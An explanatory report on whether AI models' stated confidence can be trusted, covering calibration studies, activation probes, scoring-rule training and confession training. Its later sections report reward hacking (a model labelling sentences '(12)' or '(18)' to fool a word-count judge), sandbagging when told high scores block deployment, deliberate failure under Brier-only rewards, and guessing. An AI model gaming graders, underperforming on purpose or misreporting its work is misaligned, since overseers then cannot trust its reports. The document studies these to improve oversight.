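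The first result is "likely" on both the American and the NATO scales. The second is "likely" on the American scale but an "even chance" on the NATO scale. The model's judgment about the group is the same in both calculations. The results differ only because one calculation uses the model's stated confidence in the plate when it should have used the test result.

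## How well do AI systems judge their own answers, and do they do it better than outsiders?

The license plate reader that stated 96% confidence but was right 70% of the time at night was an invented example. In measurements from 2026, AI systems overstated their accuracy by about as much on hard questions, but often understated it on easy ones. Some models' confidence figures are also good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Whether an evaluator should use these figures depends on how much he could find out without them.

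Research on how well AI systems judge their own answers goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues had models assess their own answers and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer (described in Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Confidence changes less than difficulty does

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a method that suited the results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

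Subtracting nine points from every figure would not work, as one of the six sets, LifeEval, shows. The researchers give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as a man who has lived to 80. The model guesses his age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. U.S. life tables supply the real probability for that guess. The researchers can make the question harder by narrowing the range, without changing anything else.

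When the guess had to fall within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Subtracting nine points from both stated figures would leave the first far too high and push the second further below the real probability.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long found it in people. It can arise without vanity if confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, because confidence will then be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The other question sets fit it. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they were usually right.

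On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, judged their own guesses much better than the other six. The reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%, while the others stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% and scored 53.0%. Both groups were about equally good at the task itself, on which the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The reasoning models also tended to be larger, so reasoning alone may not explain the difference.

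Two features of the study limit what an evaluator can conclude from it. The models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers also kept only the questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the law school set from 230 to 86. The excluded questions may have been harder.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An overconfident model can still generally give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, as the four invented systems showed. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can train on them. They asked 15 models each question three times.

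A quarter of the questions are calculations, and another quarter require the model to picture a physical event, for example to work out where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Some ask for an exact word from a famous book. The rest are meant to be answerable only by someone who was there, such as what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on April 1, 2026.

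Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidence levels were close to 25% or above 80%.

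A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual confidence figures reduced that error by a little over a quarter. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored about 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. The volunteer's actual figures reduced that error by half. This volunteer made more mistakes than the model but was better at recognizing them, though one person is a very small sample.

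Some of the scores measure something other than self-knowledge. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%. The strongest models also guessed the "unknowable" answers correctly far more than one time in four, so the answer options may have contained clues. The scoring therefore treated their stated 25% confidence as underconfidence, although 25% is sensible for a question a model cannot answer.

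On easy trivia, stated confidence can look excellent. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then dropped one with a disputed answer. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet.

This is a very small test. DeepSeek gave nine wrong answers and Sonnet eight, so each mistake has a large effect on the result. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake, with more confidence than in any of its 90 right answers, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to 0.86.

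Marking a right answer wrong can also make a model look overconfident. An automatic check against the official answers put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86% and Sonnet's at 88%. The researchers then read every answer marked wrong and found that some were right, which raised the figures to 90.9% and 91.9%. In one case, the official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers did not recheck the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

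Results on mathematics are much weaker. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where 0.5 is chance. The training method proposed in the paper beats all three, but these are small, cheap models, so the figures are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

None of these tests covers the strongest models available in autumn 2026, and those models may not judge themselves better just because they are newer. On ConfidenceBench, larger models beat smaller models from the same family, but Flash-Lite scored worse than Google's previous generation. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures, although the Claude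 models were an exception.

### The same answer with a different figure

Even a good AUROC describes a model's confidence figures only under the conditions of the test. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that a model's confidence in an answer depends heavily on who appears to have given it. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Each model saw a question with one of the four options given as the answer, then assessed that answer. The answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other.

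| How the researchers obtained the figure | Average rise when the answer appeared as the model's own |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points |

Models varied widely around the averages. For stated percentages, the rise was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B.

The researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own answers, so three out of four were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them. The amount of overconfidence in this experiment therefore doesn't carry over directly to normal use. An answer's place in the conversation is not evidence about the subject of the question, though one could argue that a system which is usually more accurate than its users should trust its own answers more. A reader who sees only "90%" can't tell how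 much of that figure is due to the answer's place in the conversation. As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, which improved calibration in their tests.

This effect may not explain all overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also finds that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, overestimate their success, but concludes that a preference for their own work is not the reason.

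A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues asked each model again how likely the same 99 trivia answers were to be right. One new request used different words, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%. The confidence figures changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed the 80% mark, so an analyst who checks every answer below 80% would have checked different ones depending on the wording. For Sonnet, part of the change may be random, because its provider does not let users turn off the randomness in its replies.

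*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks ask for confidence in a single wording and assume that other wordings would give the same result. A record of how often a model is right when it reports 90% confidence is therefore valid only for the wording used in the test.

### Can an outsider predict the mistakes as well?

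Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in its answer about the capital of France and 50% in its answer about the year a small village got its first school. Someone who had never used the model would make the same prediction, because most systems can name capitals but few can date a village school. The two figures are therefore not evidence of privileged access, which requires a system to have information about its own reliability that an outsider could not get from its questions and answers.

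Much of a model's stated confidence seems to reflect this kind of public information. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence, on a five-point scale, with how famous the subject of each question was and with whether the model had already answered it correctly. The models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. In GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, fame predicted confidence better than knowledge did, while in Claude the two predicted it about equally well. Among obscure subjects, the models were slightly more confident about facts they knew, but knowing the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

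Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for privileged access by having models predict both their own results and each other's. They collected Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model marked each one right or wrong using the official answers. They then trained both Llama and Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size from a different company, on the marked answers to predict which of Llama's answers to new questions were right. They repeated the test with Qwen's answers. If models have privileged access, each should predict its own results better than the other model does.

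Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both Qwen's results and Llama's. However, Qwen also knows more of the official answers (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%), so it could have recognized more of Llama's mistakes because it knew the subject better. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) objects more generally that tests of whether models can judge their own answers often mix self-knowledge with knowledge of the world.

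The researchers therefore repeated the test, showing each model only the question and asking it to predict whether it or the other model would answer correctly. Knowing the subject now gave Qwen much less of an advantage. Llama's predictions about itself were correct 77.6% of the time, and Qwen scored 78.2% on the same task.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right and a predictor that always answered "right" would score about as well as either predictor. If neither beats a constant guess, the test could easily miss a real difference between them. The researchers also found a similar pattern for Qwen's results, in other model families, and without any training, so their conclusion that models have little self-knowledge does not depend on these two figures alone.

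Their second finding is more useful to an evaluator. They trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the graded answers of eight models and compared its predictions with each target model's P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true.

| Model that gave the answers | AUROC of its own figure | AUROC of the outside predictor | Was this model in the predictor's training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
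| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | No |

The table shows how much it helps to learn from past results, since the outside predictor was trained on thousands of graded answers and the models' own confidence figures were not based on such training. It does not show that the models lack self-knowledge. A small outside predictor that had never seen an answer from Phi-3-mini was far better at separating that model's right answers from its wrong ones than Phi-3-mini's own confidence figure was. For Qwen3 32B, the outside predictor was only slightly better.

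The predictor did not carry over as well to new kinds of questions. When the researchers moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, it still sorted answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its average calibration gap was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its estimates with marked answers from 5% of TriviaQA reduced the gap to 3.1 points. An outside evaluator therefore needs some marked answers from each new subject, though perhaps not many.

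### Questions that only one model gets right

Such tests might miss privileged access even if it exists. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. On the remaining 20, each model is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. An outsider who predicted that the first model would be right wherever the second was right, and wrong wherever it was wrong, would be correct on 80 questions without knowing anything about the first model. Any special knowledge the first model has of itself could show up only on the other 20.

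Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *Masked by Consensus* around this problem. They compared Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three models with seven to nine billion parameters each. The models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions.

The researchers read the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, rather than asking the models for a confidence figure. They recorded these activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether the answer would be right. One probe used the activations of the model whose answers were being predicted, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. The researchers trained the probes on all the training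 questions, then looked separately at test questions on which one model was right and the other wrong.

On the full set of questions, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage over the outsiders'. On the questions that divided the models, the model's own activations outperformed the outsiders' for all three models on all three factual datasets, but still had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that whether a model can recall a fact depends on what that particular model has stored, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem by reading it.

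The advantage on factual questions is small. In a further test, the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an outsider. The statistically significant advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. Only one of the four models had a significant advantage on Mintaka, one of the three factual datasets.

The absolute scores matter even more to an evaluator than these differences. Readers can calculate them because the researchers report each advantage both as a difference and as a share of the gap between the outsider's score and a perfect 1. On the two datasets where the advantage was consistent, the model's own activations score roughly 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance, so they hardly separate right answers from wrong ones even where they have an advantage. Individual layers did somewhat better, but the best reached only about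 0.6.

The test may also be unfair to the outsider. In the example of the 100 questions, copying the second model's results gives the wrong prediction on every question that only one of the two models answers correctly. A probe that has learned to recognize when the second model succeeds will be misled in the same way. This cannot fully explain the small advantage on factual questions, because outsiders had the same handicap in mathematics and still kept up, but it makes that advantage harder to interpret.

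An evaluator also can't pick out these questions in advance, because he would have to know which model was right. But he can ask two models the same question and compare their answers. If the answers differ and only one answer can be correct, at least one model is wrong, which is a good reason to check, regardless of their stated confidence.

Researchers have also tested whether models know more about their own behavior than outsiders do, with mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's behavior, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found instead that a model's explanation of its own behavior was more helpful for predicting what it would do than another model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger. Neither result settles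 whether models know when they are wrong, because a model could predict its own answer without knowing whether that answer is correct.

### Reading the activations instead of asking

In the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues, the small advantage appeared in the model's activations, not in its written output. Like token probabilities, activations are measurements that someone else takes of the system. The evaluator can use any useful information they contain without relying on the system's statements about itself.

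Several studies find that a model's activations contain more information than its stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a forecasting model called EF-8B. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. The average calibration gap was 9.3 points for stated confidence and 4.4 points for a probe of its activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested. The probes were mostly better calibrated when they used activations from after the model had solved the problem rather than before.

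Stated confidence and the probe may measure different things. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the activation pattern that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the pattern behind stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models whose calculations had received corrupted input. A probe could detect the corruption, but stated confidence reflected little more than whether the final answer looked plausible. An evaluator who had only the stated confidence might therefore accept a wrong answer because it looked plausible.

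The probe usually does better in these comparisons because it was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the model's stated confidence was not adjusted using them. An evaluator with the same marked answers could also correct EF-8B's figures, by treating "93%" as 70%, but the corrected figures would be no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Asking a model to judge its own answer also works better in some models than the summaries suggest. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness from activations with about 75% accuracy and wrote that asking the models barely beat always guessing the more common result. That is true of Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, where always guessing the more common result was correct 59.1% of the time, asking 59.9% and one of the activation methods 77.9%. But in the newer Llama 3 8B, asking was correct 78.9% of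 the time and the same activation method 78.2%.

Activations do not always reveal much. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe on Gemma 3 27B just before it answered had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that much of what a probe detects early in a model's reasoning is how hard the question is. After accounting for difficulty, the paper found that activations added little to comparisons between different questions but could still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

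Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which an agency has if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. An analyst who uses a commercial chatbot over the internet usually lacks that access and has to rely on the stated figure, repeated answers and the system's record.

### When the stated figure is worth using

An evaluator can treat a model's stated confidence as further evidence and work out how much it changes his existing estimate. Suppose he has checked many similar answers from the model and estimates a 70% chance that a new one is right, or odds of 7 to 3, while the model's stated confidence is 95%.

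If a model states 95% confidence for 80% of its right answers of a given kind and also for 80% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a signal accompanies right and wrong answers, is 80/80, or 1. Someone who already put the chance of a right answer at 70% has no reason to change that estimate after seeing the 95%.

If the model instead states 95% for 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds double to 14 to 3, so the chance that an answer stated at 95% is right rises to about 82%. An evaluator who ignored the stated confidence would then lose useful evidence.

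How much a system's stated confidence figure adds to a good outside prediction depends largely on whether the system has privileged access. Without such access, the prediction can in principle include everything the figure contains, so an evaluator loses little by ignoring the figure, but with it, the figure may add information that no outside prediction could. Experiments so far suggest that systems have little privileged access in mathematics and a small amount in factual recall. The evidence for factual recall comes from activations, and a system's stated figure may not reflect the information found there.

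The argument depends on the evaluator having a good outside prediction, and many evaluators don't. An analyst with a new model, an unfamiliar subject and no checked answers has no alternative to the model's stated confidence. If that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Claude Sonnet 5's did on trivia, it could be very helpful in choosing what to check first, even if another model could in principle have predicted the same mistakes. The analyst would still need to check some answers to find out whether it works as well on his own questions.

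### From short answers to long reports

Nearly all of these tests use questions with one short, known answer. An analyst is more likely to ask for a report of several pages, for example on an armed group's fuel supplies, and that report may contain dozens of claims. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) says the usual ways of calibrating confidence largely fail for such reports, because nobody has a definitive correct version to check each one against.

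One confidence figure for the whole report would mean very little, since it could refer to the main conclusion or to every sentence. A figure for each claim is better, but these figures are hard to combine. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they all depend on one fact, such as the identity of a truck, and are right whenever that fact is right, the chance is 95%. A reader can't tell from the figures alone which case applies. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence for claims that depend on one another as an unsolved problem.

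Barkan found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, so the good LifeEval results may not apply to long tasks. Some models became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures, but others did not.

There is only a little direct evidence on longer texts. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was lower for the contradicted claims (83.0%) than for the supported ones (91.9%), as it should be, but an analyst who checked only claims with confidence below 80% would probably have missed some of the false ones. One of the five had a confidence of at least 90%.

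Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and finding them took more work than marking trivia answers. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with the Wikipedia articles, without seeing DeepSeek's confidence figures, and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers then checked those 20 and found that Sonnet was wrong about 15.

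## Can training make a system state its confidence honestly?

A model's confidence figures depend partly on what its developers reward in training. If they reward only right answers, the model gets no extra reward for an accurate confidence figure. Developers can also score the confidence figure with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. In experiments with small models, this removed most of the calibration gap on the kind of question used in training, but only about half of it on other kinds.

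Honesty is different from calibration. A forecaster who states what he believes is honest even if he is wrong, but he is calibrated only if his stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Developers cannot look up what a model believes, so they compare its stated confidence with how often it is right.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an analyst believes his answer has probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. His expected Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

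This expands to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term stays the same whatever he states. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so his expected penalty is lowest when he states exactly what he believes.

This depends on squaring the gap. The next table compares the Brier score with two other ways to score an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty if it equals the plain gap | Expected reward if only right answers count |
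|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference between an analyst's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), an analyst who is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty. His stated confidence has no effect on his score if he is rewarded only for right answers.

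Under the Brier score, an analyst can state his confidence honestly and still be wrong. If he is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, he will state 90%, expecting an average penalty of 0.09 but receiving an average of 0.25. In training, however, software scores a model's outputs many thousands of times and adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that score well more likely. The model's stated confidence should then move toward its actual success rate, to the extent that it can distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

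### Rewards for right answers encourage guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this with a school exam on which a student loses nothing by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under this scoring, even a random date earns more on average (1/365 of a point) than admitting ignorance.

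The researchers proved that when a test scores answers as simply right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know", admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. A developer who wants a high place on the leaderboards therefore has a reason to train a model that guesses. The evidence doesn't show how much of any particular model's overconfidence this incentive caused. Nature published a later paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

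They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% (although the paper prints two) and nine at 90%. At the 75% threshold, a test-taker with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering, so should say "I don't know". At the 50% threshold, the same test-taker expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points and should answer.

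### Scoring the answer and the figure together

Training a model on the Brier score alone can make its stated confidence accurate but its answers useless, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small Qwen model rewarded only for right answers learned to solve 95% of the easy problems in a mathematics collection. When trained on the Brier score alone, it solved almost none and sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

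Adding one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty removes the incentive to fail on purpose. A model that states its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0% and 50%. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, so it becomes the better choice on hard questions. When Tan and colleagues doubled the penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions in one set fell by about half, from 21% to about 10%, while accuracy on the easiest fell by about a sixth, from 63% to 53%.

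They also prove that this kind of reward is closely related to the threshold test. Stating 70% confidence amounts to taking the test at every threshold at once, answering when the threshold is below 70% and declining when it is above.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the combined reward and tested it on Qwen2.5 7B. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analyzed its own uncertainty and stated its confidence as a figure. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

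| Source of the confidence figure | HotpotQA answers right | AUROC on HotpotQA | Average gap on HotpotQA | Average gap on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 points | 40 points |
| Model with a reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 46 points |
| Separate classifier that judged that model's answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 points | 24 points |
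| Model with the combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 21 points |

The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37, the same score it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with this. On HotpotQA, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller than before training, but only because it gave more right answers. The gap grew on the other datasets.

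The combined reward barely reduced accuracy, and on HotpotQA it nearly eliminated the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The model's Brier score was 0.21. Stating 62.1% for every answer would have scored about 0.235, so the model's individual confidence figures reduced the error by about a tenth. Most of the improvement was in the general level of confidence, and the model's stated confidence still often failed to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

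The separate classifier allows a comparison between self-grading and outside grading. The researchers trained it from the same base model on answers they had marked, and it did nearly as well as the self-report on HotpotQA. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it was better than the self-report at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The self-report caught up when the researchers first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

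When the researchers asked the model trained with a reward for right answers only to analyze its uncertainty, its gap on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the combined reward had a gap of 9 points even without writing any analysis.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method and tried to improve it. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with the combined reward and measured an average gap of 20 points on other subjects. Their own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalizes high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and, when the answer was right, a mismatch between the two confidence figures. This reduced the gap to 16 points, but the AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the figures were barely better than chance at picking out wrong answers. On the newer Qwen3 8B, the gap fell from 22 points to 17 and the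 AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

The extra penalties also change which stated confidence scores best. If both have full weight, a model with a 70% chance of being right scores best by stating about 58%. Smaller weights reduce this gap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from penalties that encourage the model to understate its confidence, which offsets overconfidence. That can be useful to a reader, but the Brier score doesn't reward understatement.

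### Training on examples of doubt

A developer can also train a model on examples of the confidence it should state. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the researcher asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and counted the right answers. He turned each count into a target confidence, from 5% for no right answers to 95% for ten. He then trained the model to give its most common answer to each question and state the target confidence.

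His preregistered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and under the plan's rules the project should have stopped. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. The training data therefore contained hardly any examples of doubt, and the model learned to state 95% confidence on almost every question.

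The researcher then tried again without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that received the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the information in the targets. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22% of the time. Accuracy fell again, this time by 7.5 points. An analyst could sort answers by these confidence figures but could not treat them as probabilities. The second attempt was also exploratory and covered one small model, so it needs replication.

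### Rewarding a separate confession

Training gives a model less incentive to hide a fault if admitting it carries no penalty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this "confession" for honesty alone, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

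In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a percentage of all cases, including those without a violation, so the percentage of violations it failed to confess could be much higher. OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own model and describes the work as a small proof of concept.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had failed to follow an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. Clear confessions became less common only in a test that gave the model a reason to perform badly on purpose, by warning that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of these cases, the model admitted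 giving wrong answers but did not say why.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related research in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. Training in one kind of admission may therefore carry over to another.

A confession is more useful for revealing that a model broke an instruction than that it holds a false belief. According to OpenAI, in almost all the violations that confessions missed, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. The analyst might therefore learn from a confession that a model never opened the land registry it cited. If the model had learned the wrong leaseholder's name in training, its confession would probably not mention the error.

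### Someone else has to check the answers

Damani and colleagues could score confidence because they had an official answer to every question. The targets in the Gemma experiment came from the model's own repeated answers, but counting the correct ones still required an answer key. Many of an analyst's questions, such as whether an armed group plans to move its fuel, have no confirmed answer when the model responds, and may never have one.

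The evidence partly supports the view that a model can learn to state its confidence honestly on questions with known answers and then do the same on other questions. The combined reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 40 points to 21. This is a large improvement, but the confidence figures are still too inaccurate to accept without a check. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

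Confession training goes further, because its judge works without an answer key. The judge rewards an account that the model supports with evidence, and OpenAI suggests that a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. That may hold for what the model did, since the evidence is in its own work, but it is less likely to hold for events outside that work, such as what happened in a quarry.

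### A model can learn to predict the grader

When people cannot grade every answer, developers often use another language model to do it. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept a confident bluff, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may distort the confidence levels a model learns to state.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, and the grader passes 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The grader then passes 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%, of all its answers. The model now gets its best expected Brier score by stating 78.5% confidence, because that is the chance of a pass. It would look perfectly calibrated by this grader's marks while overstating its accuracy by 8.5 points. A grader that rejects right answers because of their wording would teach the model to understate its accuracy.

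A developer can correct for the grader's errors if more careful people have marked a sample of the answers, because the sample shows how often the grader passes right and wrong answers. If it passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 78.5% implies that the share of right answers is (78.5 − 40) / (95 − 40) = 0.7. The correction fails if the grader passes a larger share of wrong answers on new subjects, and the error rates are hard to find if the checkers make the same mistakes as the grader.

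OpenAI has a stronger reply for confessions, based on an experiment in which its researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge often accepted this. As training continued, the judge scored the answers higher even though they were getting worse. The confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

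Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing how often false and honest confessions would succeed. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more when the judge can verify it more than half the time. A judge can easily verify a fault once someone has pointed it out. This argument applies only when there is a fault that the model can point to. The judge could not verify a statement of 70% confidence in a leaseholder's name in the same way.

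### A good average can hide a bad subset

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence each time. Of the first 980 answers, 882 (90%) are right. The other 20 all concern quarry leases, and all are wrong. Overall, 88.2% of the answers are right, so the model seems overconfident by less than two points, but for an analyst who asks only about quarry leases, it is overconfident by 90 points.

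A random check of 50 of the 1,000 answers could easily miss this. There is about a 35% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. Even if it contains one or two, the checker would have no reason to suspect quarry leases, because he would expect about five wrong answers anyway.

The Brier score does penalize these 20 wrong answers heavily. They are 2% of the total but account for 16.2 of the 104.4 penalty points, or about 16%. Lowering the model's stated confidence in them would improve its score, so training should lower it if the training data includes such questions and the model can distinguish them from the rest. An evaluator can also calculate calibration separately for each subject, but must think of the right subjects and have enough graded answers in each.

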